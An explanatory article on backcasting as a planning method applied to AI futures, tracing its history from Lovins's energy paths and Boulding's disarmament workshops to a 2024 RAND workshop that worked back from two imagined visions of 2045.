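# Backcasting from a good 2050: asking "what went right?" about AI

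## What does the exercise ask, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Backcasting is a planning method that starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that could lead to it. Energy analysts developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and planners now use it for transport, water, food and cities. Some people have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), including the founders of AI2050, a research-funding programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. They ask researchers to suppose that it is 2050 and that AI "has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society", and then to answer the question "What happened?"

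The question calls for a history of how the good outcome came about. An estimate that the outcome is 60 per cent likely doesn't answer it, and neither does a description of how pleasant life in 2050 will be. When Schmidt Futures launched the programme, its co-chair James Manyika also asked which problems people had solved and which opportunities they had taken to achieve the outcome. A good answer therefore names problems and says who solved them and roughly when. "What went right?" is a handy label for exercises of this type, but the programme's own wording is "What happened?", which is more open because the history of a good outcome may include accidents, narrow escapes and luck.

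Statisticians use the word backcasting for something else, the estimation of unknown past values of a variable from values they know.

### One concern, four questions

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer, Dreborg and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies of the future by what their users want to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) places backcasting wholly under the question about targets. The premortem, a technique from business, adds a question about failure. The differences are easiest to see when all of these questions are applied to one hypothetical result, a halving of the cancer death rate by 2050 with AI's help. Some of the AI2050 fellows whom Schmidt Sciences named in November 2025 will work on medical research.

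| Exercise | What people take as given | The question | The form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The present and its trends | How likely is it that AI-aided research will halve the cancer death rate by 2050? | A probability or a range |
| Exploratory scenario | The present and a few large uncertainties | What might AI do to cancer research by 2050? | Several different stories |
| Backcast | The wanted result | It is 2050 and the death rate has halved with AI's help. What would have to have happened? | A dated chain of events and decisions |
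| Premortem | A plan, and its failure | The plan to halve the death rate with AI has failed. Why? | A list of causes |

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, usually with a probability. Surveys of experts' expectations are a looser kind of forecast, because they report shares of experts rather than probabilities. In one from early 2024, by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future, more than half of the experts expected AI to have a mostly beneficial effect on healthcare by 2040, and more than half expected more harm than good for privacy, wealth inequality and elections. An expert can expect AI to benefit healthcare without any idea of how that would come about.

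Aalto University's teaching page *Scenarios* defines a scenario as a sketch of a hypothetical future, which may describe a state of the world, the developments that lead to one, or both. People who write exploratory scenarios write several, to see how different the future could be. In their public lectures *Beyond the Crises* (2010), Wilkinson and Robinson both warned against reading scenarios as predictions. Wilkinson, who had spent nearly ten years on Shell's scenario team, described a scenario that Britain's financial regulator drew up in the run-up to the financial crisis and then dropped as too improbable. She thought the regulator had judged the scenario as if it were a forecast, and so missed the chance to think through an uncomfortable possibility.

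A backcast starts with a vision, which describes the desired future, and connects the present to it through a pathway, a dated chain of events and decisions. It takes some discipline to keep the means out of the vision. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) gives an example from energy: ending fossil carbon emissions belongs in the vision, while shifting from oil to biofuels is only a means. In the cancer case, the vision is the halved death rate. Adding that AI reads every scan would rule out, from the start, every pathway that doesn't involve scans. Practical guides also include signs to watch for along the way. For example, under United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) guidance, country staff turn the backcast into a sequence of steps with milestones and indicators.

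Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, complicates a backcast about AI. A forecaster can estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by a given year. Someone writing a backcast chooses whether AGI is part of the 2050 they imagine, an event on the way there, or something that never arrives. Two people who choose differently are explaining different worlds, even if both call the result "hugely beneficial".

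A premortem is similar to a backcast but starts from an imagined failure instead of a success. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The project leader begins by telling the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. In an ordinary review, they would list what might go wrong instead of explaining what went wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on whether this change of tense helps. A premortem also requires an existing plan, whereas people who backcast often have no plan yet and hope to come away with one.

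### Three moves

In a what-went-right exercise, participants pick an outcome they want, assume it has happened, and explain how it came about, working back from the end date to the present.

Backcasting assumes the outcome so that present trends limit people's thinking less. People who must first agree on whether something will happen tend to reason from what is happening now. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, a span over which many trends break. Robinson says the method is concerned with "how desirable futures can be attained", not which futures are likely (quoted in Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014, *Back to the Future*). Kishita and colleagues go further and deny that backcasting and prediction overlap at all, because prediction needs some stability in the system under study, while planners backcast when the goal requires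 the system to change. In Höjer's version, analysts check early on whether they could reach the goal without structural change, in which case ordinary planning is enough.

By that check, a person who expects AI to benefit society by default, with present firms, laws and incentives unchanged, has little need for a backcast. Anyone who takes the AI2050 question seriously has already accepted that a good outcome depends on people doing things they are not yet doing.

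Choosing a desired outcome reduces the number of futures to consider. With three options at each of five stages, someone who starts from today faces 243 possible histories (3 to the fifth power). Someone who starts from a desired outcome can drop every history that doesn't lead there. A loose vision rules out few histories, so it saves hardly any work. Saglietti and colleagues describe starting from the desired outcome as a reversal of the usual priority, in which planners ask what is feasible before what is desirable. This approach also drops the futures that nobody wants, including some that a prudent planner would prepare for. Kishita and colleagues therefore allow a backcast to start from an undesirable endpoint as well, though the AI exercises mostly start from a good one.

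Working backwards is supposed to draw attention to choices. Participants start from the result and ask what was in place just before it, and who decided to put it there. PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a government body, treats this reverse analysis as the determining feature of backcasting and expects it to reveal strategic choices and windows of opportunity. The theory comes from Robinson's lecture. Robinson had led the work on the scenarios chapter of an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and had watched its working groups fail to agree on a common language for uncertainty. The physical scientists tended to think in terms of likelihood, and the environmental scientists slightly more in terms of how confident they were. The scenario writers thought that the future of societies was partly a matter of choice, and that probabilities described it poorly.

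This is more persuasive to people who can make the choice than to everyone else. If a pathway to a good 2050 depends on a decision by a foreign government or a rival company, that decision is an event outside most participants' control, and they would do well to ask how likely it is.

Kok and colleagues (2011) found that exploratory and backcasting scenarios differ mainly in their vantage point and in whether they include norms. A team can change either of these without the other. A premortem, for example, keeps the assumed outcome and the backward look but replaces the wanted result with an unwanted one. The backward look is the easiest step to skip. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that some methods have people outline the pathway forwards from the present with the endpoint in mind. A team that does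 this may drift back towards the trends it set out to escape.

### What a pathway can prove

A backcast gives no probability that its outcome will occur. The participants assumed the outcome, so the story they tell about it cannot also be evidence for it. To get from a pathway to a probability, somebody has to make a forecast of each step. Suppose that a pathway has five steps, and that a forecaster gives each one an 80 per cent chance once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole pathway is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Other routes may lead to the same place, so this sets only a floor under the probability of the outcome:

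P(outcome) ≥ P(pathway) × P(outcome given the pathway)

The backcast does not provide the 80 per cent figures. Each step a participant adds to make the story more convincing is another thing that has to happen, so a more detailed pathway is less probable.

Robinson would reply that likelihood is the wrong thing to ask for. According to the 2010 lecture, economists cannot predict output three months ahead, so odds on a society a century away mean little. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures but a weaker one to do without any, because a funder who can fund only one of two pathways still has to judge which has the more believable steps. Wilson and colleagues, who compare backcasting with formal decision analysis, note that uncertainty underpins backcasting but that the method does not address it.

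One pathway shows at most that a route is conceivable, and it takes more work to show that the route is feasible. Kishita and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which researchers ran simulations to find technologically feasible ways to cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. When a group writes a story about AI in an afternoon, nobody has tested its feasibility in this way.

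It is also easy to mistake steps that would bring about an outcome for steps that the outcome requires. *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization* (2024) defines backcasting as working back from a desired outcome to find the "necessary conditions, actions, or interventions" for it. Strictly, a condition is necessary if the outcome cannot come about without it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if together they bring the outcome about. A single pathway offers, at best, a sufficient set. Suppose one participant explains the halved cancer death rate by saying that hospitals agreed in 2031 to pool their patient records, AI systems learned to spot early tumours from them, and screening spread. Those steps may well be sufficient, but pooled records are necessary only within that story. Another participant may get to the same death rate through drugs that AI designs from laboratory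 data. Somebody who confuses necessary with sufficient conditions will campaign for pooled records as if they were the only way to reach the outcome.

Planners can sometimes show that a step is necessary, as Damsø and colleagues did when planning for the Danish Region of Zealand to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. They estimated that, without intervention, the region's yearly energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050, while local renewable sources could supply 129. Every route to the goal must therefore cut projected demand by at least 58 petajoules. (They thought savings could bring demand down to 75.) This conclusion depends on their assumptions. They excluded imported biomass, and the 129 leaves out geothermal heat, for which they had no meaningful estimate. If enough imports were allowed, the savings would no longer be necessary. The example also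 shows that a backcast can include forecasts, here a projection of demand, without being a forecast itself.

People who backcast about AI can rarely do calculations like these. Instead, they can write several pathways to the same vision and see which conditions appear in all of them, or take a condition that everyone thinks is essential and try to write a good 2050 without it. If they succeed, the condition isn't necessary, but if they fail, it may be because the condition is necessary or because the writers all share the same assumptions.

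### Vague goals and unrealistic ones

The vision is the easiest part of the exercise to criticise, because "hugely beneficial to society" doesn't specify what the benefit is, who receives it or how large it must be. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls being asked for an optimistic view of the same year and first answering "that we survive all this". Nearly everyone shares that hope, but few specific steps follow from it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that asked participants to picture the world they wanted to live in ten years on, and then to backcast from it. They wanted human connection, democratic governance and sustainability. Few people would oppose those goals, but they are far removed from the proposals the organisers had to derive from them, which concerned how developers should share AI systems.

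The other complaint is that the goals are unrealistic. Kishita and colleagues point out that some futures people prefer are not possible. Participants who agree to assume the outcome also agree not to ask whether it is possible. Saglietti and colleagues, who favour the method, admit that it can end in wishful thinking. An organiser who tries to address one complaint tends to invite the other. Replacing a "hugely beneficial" 2050, which nobody can show is out of reach, with a halved cancer death rate lets anyone compare the goal with how fast the rate has fallen so far.

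## Where did planning backwards from a wanted future come from?

Backcasting has two origins. In the 1970s, energy analysts chose measurable goals and calculated whether a country could reach them. Late in that decade, peace activists began asking people to imagine a world without weapons and then to recall how it had come about. The word backcasting comes from the energy analysts, but the AI2050 question is closer in form to the one asked in the activists' workshops.

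People were planning from a goal before either group did. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes *la prospective*, a French school of planning that Gaston Berger started in 1957. Pierre Massé, who brought its ideas into France's national plan for the early 1960s, described the work as "not so much about divining the future as constructing it". The French planners also saw that a government could not construct a future alone. They drew up what they called scientific utopias, hoping that other people would come to share the goal.

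### Lovins and the two energy paths

*Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), an article in *Foreign Affairs* by a consultant physicist, compared two paths the United States might follow over the next fifty years. The country then used about 75 quads of primary energy a year. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, and primary energy is measured before losses in power stations and refineries.) Most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170 quads, which planners expected to supply with coal, Arctic and offshore oil, and 450 to 800 nuclear reactors. Lovins called this the "hard" path. On the "soft" path, Americans would use about 95 quads in 2000 and less after that, and small-scale renewable sources would meet virtually all their energy needs by 2025.

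Lovins thought that planners had arrived at the hard path by extending the recent past, "one power station at a time", whereas the soft path "works backward from a strategic goal". Each new power station may seem a sensible way to meet next year's demand, but a planner who considers only the next station will not find the soft path. Lovins also thought that planners could not put off the choice indefinitely, because money and years spent on the hard path would put the soft path out of reach.

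Transport fuel shows what working backwards meant in practice. Suppose the goal is to run American transport without oil early in the twenty-first century. If vehicles become three times as efficient, they need a third of the fuel. Alcohol made from farm and forest waste could supply it, but a gallon of alcohol holds only half to two-thirds of the energy in a gallon of gasoline, so the country would need 50 to 70 per cent as many gallons as it then used of gasoline. American brewers and winemakers already produced 5 per cent as many gallons, so the new industry would have to be ten to fourteen times the size of theirs, which Lovins judged reasonable. The calculation leaves out diesel and jet fuel and assumes that people will travel no more than they did in 1976, but a critic can find those gaps because the steps are visible.

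Lovins's article soon drew criticism. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten hostile essays, one subtitled "A Path Too Soft to Travel". Lovins had called the proportions in both paths "only indicative and illustrative". In 2012 RMI, Lovins's own institute, wrote that American energy use had closely matched the soft-path graph, though the country still relied on fossil fuels. The match doesn't show that the article influenced American energy use.

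### Robinson's complaint and procedure

John Robinson, whose later work supplied much of the theory in the previous section, coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited Lovins's backward-looking analysis. He complained that energy forecasts reproduced the policies they assumed. A forecaster projects demand from current prices, subsidies and building rules, and planners build enough supply to meet it. Because supply is then plentiful, there is little reason to change the prices or the rules, and demand grows as projected. The forecast then seems to be independent evidence for the policies it assumed.

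WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* uses road traffic to show how a forecast can help fulfil itself. An agency that predicts 50 per cent more traffic in ten years builds roads for it, whereas an agency that sets out to cut traffic by 20 per cent needs quite different policies. A forecast can also lead to plans that help make it wrong. Lovins described electricity companies whose building programmes pushed up prices, which slowed the growth in demand and left them with too many power stations. Either way, forecasters cannot treat demand as independent of policy.

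In a 1988 paper, *Unlearning and Backcasting*, Robinson argued that people would have to unlearn some of their habitual questions about the future. Robinson's 1990 paper then laid out a procedure for national studies, in six steps. Lovins wrote fourteen years earlier and did not follow it, but the 1976 figures are detailed enough to show how it works:

1. **Determine the objectives.** The analyst settles the purpose of the study, the territory, the period and the number of scenarios. Here the question is whether the United States can avoid the hard path between 1976 and 2000, and one scenario will do.
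2. **Specify goals, constraints and targets.** The target is 95 quads in 2000. The constraints are that the country phases out nuclear power and that people live about as comfortably as before.
3. **Describe the present system.** The country uses 75 quads. Of the energy that reaches users, 58 per cent provides heat and 38 per cent provides motion. Only the remaining 4 per cent goes to lighting, electronics and similar uses.
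4. **Specify the exogenous variables,** meaning those that the scenario takes from outside. Let the economy grow by 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that Lovins assumed when costing President Ford's energy programme, and let demand for warmth, light and travel grow with it.
5. **Carry out the scenario analysis.** The analyst works out what the system must look like at the end date, and at points in between, for the figures to agree.
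6. **Carry out the impact analysis.** The analyst examines the social, economic and environmental effects, compares them with the goals, and revises the scenario if they conflict.

The scenario analysis in this example comes down to one formula:

energy needed in 2000 = 75 × (1.035)^24 ÷ efficiency gain

Growth of 3.5 per cent a year over 24 years multiplies demand by about 2.28. With no gain in efficiency, the country would need about 171 quads, close to the top of the official range. To stay at 95 quads, Americans must get 1.8 times as much out of each unit of energy (171 ÷ 95). Lovins cited a review which found that practical measures could nearly double efficiency by about the turn of the century, so the target is achievable, but only narrowly. If efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.5, the country needs 114 quads and misses the target by 19 quads. The analyst must then relax the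 target, move the date, or look for changes in how people live, such as smaller cars.

In the impact analysis, the soft path has the advantage on cost. Lovins estimated that saving the equivalent of a barrel of oil a day generally took an investment of less than $8,000, against $200,000 to $300,000 to deliver the same energy from a new nuclear plant. Coal mining would still have to grow, though it would less than double at its peak. The weak point is the efficiency gain, because Lovins thought the obstacles to it were institutional, including more than 3,000 conflicting and often obsolete building codes that would have to be rewritten.

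### When the method fits, and who takes part

Few planning problems justify the work that backcasting takes. In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg listed the conditions that favour the method. The problem is complex and affects many parts of society, and marginal changes will not solve it. Dominant trends are part of the problem, so a forecast built on them is a poor guide. Much of the harm falls on people outside the market transactions that cause it, so prices alone won't correct it. The period is also long enough to leave real room for choice. A town that needs one more school by next autumn meets almost none of these conditions. Holmberg and Robert (2000), in *Backcasting*, likewise recommend the method for complex problems in which present trends play a part.

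Dreborg thought backcasting was more for discovering options than for justifying them. If so, there is a case for involving people who know about different options and asking them what they want. From the 1990s, researchers moved towards participatory backcasting, in which participants help to write the vision or the pathway. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), the Dutch technical university, describe visions as something many parties can build together, and as a place for them to experiment and learn. Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt, who reviewed this shift in 2006, proposed a framework that starts with examining the problem, followed by building visions, looking back from them, drawing up an agenda for action and getting organisations to take it up. Follow-up studies can check whether the organisations do so.

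Robinson moved in the same direction. In the 1982 version, the analyst fixed the desired future before starting. In *Future Subjunctive* (2003), Robinson described a "second generation" of backcasting in which the desired future emerges during the work, as members of the public try out choices and see their consequences. This resolves the question of who gave the analyst the right to choose the target, but it also makes the target harder to define.

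### Images of the future

The workshops on hoped-for futures began with a theory of history that Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist, set out in the 1950s. In *The Image of the Future*, he argued that societies with hopeful pictures of their future draw the strength to act from them, while societies without them decline. Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021), in *Looking backward to the future*, quote Polak's view that a society's past pushes it forward while "magnetic images of an idealized future" pull it. They add that critics have disputed the accuracy of his history. Even if the history is accurate, a society's success could be the cause of its hope, since people in a thriving society have good reason to be hopeful.

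Ronald Lippitt, an American social psychologist, reached a similar idea by watching groups plan. Lippitt found that people who started by listing problems became discouraged, and had them start instead from a future they would prefer. Lippitt's claim is more modest than Polak's and easier to check, because it concerns the mood and effort of people in a planning session. Lippitt and Edward Lindaman published *Choosing the Future You Prefer* in 1979.

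The Austrian writer Robert Jungk was more concerned with who had a say in the future. According to SOIF's *Imagining a non-violent world*, he and the peace researcher Johan Galtung convened a conference in Oslo in 1967 to make futures research more democratic. Jungk objected that military spending had financed nearly all of this research, directly or indirectly. In the 1970s he and colleagues developed the future workshop for people with little experience of planning. Participants first criticise the present, then imagine freely what they would like instead, and finally check which of their ideas are practicable. They plan towards the future they have imagined without pretending to look back on it.

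### Remembering how the weapons went

The American sociologist Elise Boulding added the idea of pretending to look back from the wanted future. She had translated Polak's book into English and noticed that campaigners for disarmament could not describe a disarmed world. In *A Disarmed World* (1977), she recalled a week-long 1963 seminar in Denmark on images of such a world. The economists there produced much analysis but "not one word about what the future would look like". In the late 1970s Boulding began to develop a workshop, "Imaging a World Without Weapons", with Warren Ziegler and other colleagues.

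*Imaging a Fossil Free Future* (Morrison, 2013) describes in detail a version of the procedure adapted to climate change from Boulding's notes and Ziegler's 1982 handbook. It ideally takes a weekend. Participants warm up by recalling the sights, sounds and smells of a happy memory, because they will need the same kind of detail later. Each then chooses three or four hopes for the world thirty years on. Thirty years leaves time for large changes, and many participants can expect to live that long.

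Next they imagine stepping through a gap in a thick hedge into the world thirty years later, and the hedge closes behind them. They look around and question the people they meet about schools, laws, food, work and family life. They are not yet allowed to ask whether any of it is practical. They draw what they have seen and describe it to a small group, using the past tense for anything from the year they left. The group asks what is good about each image, whether it might create new problems, and, gently, whether it is plausible. It then uses the answers to assemble a shared picture of the world.

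Participants spend hours on their vision of the future before they explain how it came about. Still imagining themselves in that future, they "remember" milestones year by year, moving back to the present. They then decide what each of them will do in the coming week, month and year. Leaving the history until later protects the vision from early objections. It also means that participants already have a stake in the outcome when they start to explain it.

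In *Imagining a Nonviolent World*, Boulding describes in unusual detail a daylong workshop for prisoners at Norfolk, Massachusetts, at the end of the 1990s. Boulding set the imagined future only ten years ahead, in 2010, to make the exercise less daunting. The men hoped for a world without war, hunger, homelessness, racism or television commercials. They drew open country, lakes, villages, lamps and lighthouses, people dancing, fishing and growing food, and hardly any cars. Two of them drew bombs falling on a city, with the caption "THIS MUST NOT HAPPEN!"

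The history they remembered, put back into forward order, included these events:

| Year | What the prisoners "remembered" |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The United States elects its first woman president |
| 2001 | A global ban on making and deploying nuclear weapons |
| 2002 | The United Nations becomes the Earth Survival Organization, and people begin to leave prison as communities learn to support them |
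| 2004 | Governments start to dismantle prisons as places of punishment, and crime falls sharply |
| 2006 | The US government returns land to Native American peoples, and every country signs a Middle East peace treaty |
| 2007 | The United States moves its arms budget to peacebuilding, and public transport replaces private cars |
| 2009 | The last nuclear weapons are gone |

The group also remembered contact with beings from outer space and the implosion of the Pentagon. Some entries form a real pathway, since the ban comes eight years before the last weapons disappear, and support in the community comes before the prisons close. But many others only assign a date to some part of the wished-for world. Boulding's account does not explain who persuaded the United States to give up its arms budget, or what they offered in return. Boulding accepted that such a future would have taken at least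 thirty years, and that the group had tacitly agreed to speed up time.

The prisoners' commitments were much smaller. Most often they promised to work on their own inner peace and development. Others promised to help people, write letters, speak up, or join a programme that teaches alternatives to violence. Prison limited what they could promise, but few people outside prison could promise to abolish an arms budget either. No one in the room was responsible for the long series of public events that would have to happen between a prisoner becoming more patient and the world disarming.

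Boulding found the same bright, green, sociable world in pictures by diplomats, soldiers, students and church groups. In *Two Cultures of Religion as Obstacles to Peace* (1986), she reported similar themes among workshop participants from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, with large cultural differences in the details. In *Image and action in peace building* (1988), she compared three groups and found that their imagery varied with their backgrounds. The common themes may reflect a hope that people everywhere share, as Boulding believed. They may also result partly from the workshop's design, since everyone is asked for their hopes before they are asked for pictures.

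In *Elise Boulding*, Boulding told Portilla (2003) about a student's master's thesis that looked at whether the workshop had lasting effects. The student gave participants the same questionnaire before the workshop, at the end of it, three months later and, as Boulding remembered it, about five years later. In the last round, their answers still differed from those they had given before the workshop. Boulding mentioned no comparison group, and people's views can also change over five years without a workshop. By her account, the questionnaire measured what participants thought about the future, not what they did about it.

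### From a number to a story

The soft-path studies, as Wilson and colleagues describe them, took a future that experts thought desirable and analysed how feasible it was. In Boulding's workshop, a group takes a future that its own members hope for and explains how it happened. The two approaches differ in who takes part and in the question they address, and one can change without the other. In Britain, the Tyndall project, described by Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios*, brought in stakeholders but kept a numerical target, a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 levels by 2050.

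The AI2050 question changes both, as Boulding's workshop did, though the similarity is in form and doesn't show that the programme's founders had Boulding in mind. The changes leave participants without a test their answers could fail. In the energy example, an answer of 114 quads means that the plan has failed and the analyst must change something. No entry in the Norfolk timeline could fail like that, because the group had set no quantity for the entries to add up to. But Lovins's sums require figures for fuel, engines and building costs, while the men at Norfolk needed one Saturday and drawing materials.

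## How is a session run, and what does it ask of participants?

On 12 June 2024, twelve people met in Washington to explain how AI had helped humanity flourish by 2045. They received a written description of this future beforehand, unlike the prisoners at Norfolk, who imagined their own disarmed world. The two exercises took about the same amount of time. RAND, an American policy research organisation, hosted the Washington session with the Long Run Institute, whose staff supplied case studies from economic history. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe the session as a pilot for a method they hope to use with policymakers.

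The participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts, executive-branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some link to RAND or the Institute, such as a seat on an advisory board. Their reading consisted of one page about the event, two pages on each of two imagined futures, and 30 pages of history. The organisers asked how powerful, widespread AI might bring about a broadly desirable future, and set aside doomsday and the existential risks of AGI.

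### Two visions of 2045

In the first vision, Rising Choir, the world economy has grown twentyfold. Humanoid robots outnumber people two to one and do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks. Solar power and batteries cost a tenth of what they did two decades earlier, and everyone receives a basic income and a basic allowance of computing power. An open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people and turns them into balanced proposals, so that the public decides directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. Regulation and technical limits have so far prevented AGI. The text follows Sofía, who adjusts household robots for jobs such as cooking traditional dishes.

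In the second vision, The Singularis, people with cybernetic and AI enhancements live in harmony with people who have none. Everyone gives about ten hours a week to community projects. AI systems allocate resources, and voters can vote on each issue themselves or delegate their vote. Aidhan, an enhanced human who manages urban farms, meets Nedd, an unenhanced ecology teacher, at a café.

Both visions include unsolved problems. People in Rising Choir still have to keep bots out of the vote and protect its secrecy. In The Singularis, society could split between the enhanced and the rest, and AI still poses existential hazards.

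Rising Choir began as an entry in a worldbuilding contest, in which teams construct a detailed and consistent imagined world. It took second place, according to *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, a podcast from the Foresight Institute, the non-profit that ran the contest. RAND staff adapted it with ChatGPT's help. They wanted a less decentralised future to present alongside it, so they wrote The Singularis themselves and edited it with Claude.

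Rising Choir is an awkward place to start if a vision should leave out the means. Direct democracy could be a goal, but V.O.I.C.E. is one particular tool for achieving it, so anyone writing a pathway to this 2045 has to explain where the tool came from and why billions of people trusted it.

### The morning: a bestseller from 2045

After an hour of introductions and briefing, the participants split into two groups, one for each vision. The organisers asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had enabled humanity to flourish, to the surprise of anyone who remembered what people expected in 2025. Each group had an hour to work out the story, including the key actions between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or got in the way. The organisers wanted the story to cover technology and science, values and community, and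 the economy and institutions.

To add realism, a professional journalist who covers AI then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if that person were the author. The spokesperson therefore faced someone whose job is to ask who did what, and when.

The Rising Choir group spent much of its hour disputing the vision. Participants compared V.O.I.C.E. with TikTok, which also shapes public opinion, but noted that a single organisation runs TikTok. They doubted that a radically decentralised tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge or use resources efficiently. They also expected national differences over data, free speech and monopoly to obstruct any global platform.

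They also questioned whether the economy could grow twentyfold, since new technology has not always made workers more productive. The world economy would have to grow by about 16 per cent every year from 2025 to 2045 (1.16 to the twentieth power is about 19.5), roughly five times its usual rate.

One of the group's objections was more useful to the exercise because participants turned it into a condition that the pathway has to meet. They noted that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060, and that the populations of Western Europe and South Korea are also expected to shrink. They concluded that Rising Choir needs either robots and productivity gains large enough to make up for the missing workers, or a shift of economic weight towards younger regions such as Latin America and Africa.

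The Singularis group sketched a pathway. Patients with chronic diseases or disabilities ask for AI implants and similar aids as treatment, and regulators approve them. The treatments improve until they give some people abilities that no human had before. The group then questioned its own story. It asked who would be treated first, given that about 60 per cent of Americans have a chronic condition, and who would decide which enhancements to allow, since some might make people better criminals. Participants also doubted the ten-hour week, because some people enjoy their work and the status it brings.

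That story has a plausible mechanism, since people accept medical uses of a technology more readily than other uses. But as Lempert and colleagues report it, the pathway has no dates and identifies its actors only as "patients" and "regulatory authorities", so a reader could not tell what anybody should do in 2025.

### History over lunch, and a second attempt

Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three case studies, mostly about the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One covered machines that displaced workers, and the wage stagnation and political movements that followed. Another showed that electricity and similar technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that stock market bubbles and crashes affected investment during that time. The last covered monopolies and how governments came to regulate them.

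The monopoly case includes a short history of something that went right, the kind participants were trying to write, with a problem, several groups of actors, a decision and a date. Around 1900, American shoppers could not tell whether mass-produced food and medicine had been adulterated. Investigative journalists exposed the abuses, consumers grew alarmed, and unease about large corporations spread. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906.

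The groups then spent another hour revising the pathways to their visions. The Rising Choir group discussed replacing institutions designed for the twentieth century. Participants cited the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that manage shared resources without state direction, and imagined a global commons with rules quite different from those of national governments. They also discussed how an economic or political shock could help bring about their vision by provoking a backlash, making new values prominent and leading people to use technology for decentralised government. The group recognised that such a shock could also end badly.

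The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed unionisation. The group suspected that large AI companies had used warnings about existential risk to propose licensing rules that would protect their position. They also worried that governments had few sources of cutting-edge advice outside those companies, and they wanted a more flexible and better-informed regulatory system.

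Lempert and colleagues conclude that the history appeared to shift the discussion from criticism of the visions to a broader view. The workshop had no control group or formal evaluation, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was due to the history. The participants had already voiced their objections in the morning and might have moved on after lunch anyway. They had also received the case studies before they arrived, so anyone who had read them had the history in mind from the start.

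There is better evidence that the case studies changed what participants discussed. Monopoly, railway regulation and research funding all came up in the afternoon, and participants borrowed the phrase "markets of the mind" from the title of a case study. It is less clear whether participants also became more imaginative. In the afternoon, the Rising Choir group decided that AI would be less transformational than some people expect, which is hard to reconcile with the future the group was supposed to explain.

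In the last session, on near-term policy, participants mainly discussed the need for subtler regulation of AI, which would check monopolies without stifling innovation, and the need for countries to cooperate on the rules. Neither recommendation depends on V.O.I.C.E. or on enhanced humans, which fits the organisers' hope of finding policies compatible with many futures. But a panel on AI policy could have reached the same conclusions without imagining 2045.

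In future workshops, the organisers would let participants create the visions, which might extend the workshop to two days. They would also provide more detail and data, particularly on jobs, wealth and the balance of power between countries, and invite a wider range of people, including members of marginalised communities and ordinary citizens. To test the method, they would survey participants before and after, analyse what they say, and compare workshops with and without the case studies.

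### Who writes the vision?

RAND supplied the visions because the participants had no shared picture of a good AI future and no time to create one. Its earlier study, *The Road to Zero*, was easier to start because it brought together people already committed to ending road deaths in the United States. AI has no such ready-made goal. The World Economic Forum and a partner commissioned an online event on positive AI futures for around 90 people. Its designers also had to rethink their usual way of planning scenarios, as one of them recalls in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*.

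A supplied vision saves time and is usually more specific than one a group of strangers could agree on in a morning. Participants can also criticize it freely, since they have little reason to defend it. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide for policymakers, lists visioning and backcasting as separate tools, the first under the question "So what for our futures?" and the second under "Now what do we do?"

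Other organisers have made time for both. The workshop in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* had one session for visions and another in which groups of seven to nine people turned them into action pathways along eight dimensions. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) reports a workshop on the semiconductor industry, held in early 2025, at which experts discussed risks, imagined ideal futures and proposed measures to reach them. It ran for five hours on each of two days, and participants spent two of those hours each day presenting their own work. Some experts were too busy to stay for both days, so thirteen people worked in three groups on the first day and eleven in two groups on the second.

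Participants will probably argue less with a vision they wrote themselves, but they may agree only because it is vague, as the openness workshop's was. Lempert and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that researchers draft a vision from published analysis and participants then adapt it. That would help with a figure like the twentyfold economy, which is open to the same objection whoever wrote it. An analyst could work out the growth rate it implies beforehand, and participants could then lower the figure or agree to explain it.

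### Planning for two futures at once

Two later workshops also worked back from more than one future. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, ran one on AI in Europe. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, ran the other with the Windfall Trust, which focuses on how the wealth AI creates is shared. In both, the organisers gave participants futures that mixed good and bad.

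| | RAND and the Long Run Institute | CEPS | Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June 2024 | Report published November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Participants | 12 | 21, of whom 6 worked for CEPS | 46 |
| Length | Seven hours | Two days | Two days |
| Imagined year | 2045 | 2045 | 2030 |
| Futures | Two that the organisers thought desirable | Two mixed ones | Two mixed ones, "Slow" and "Fast" |
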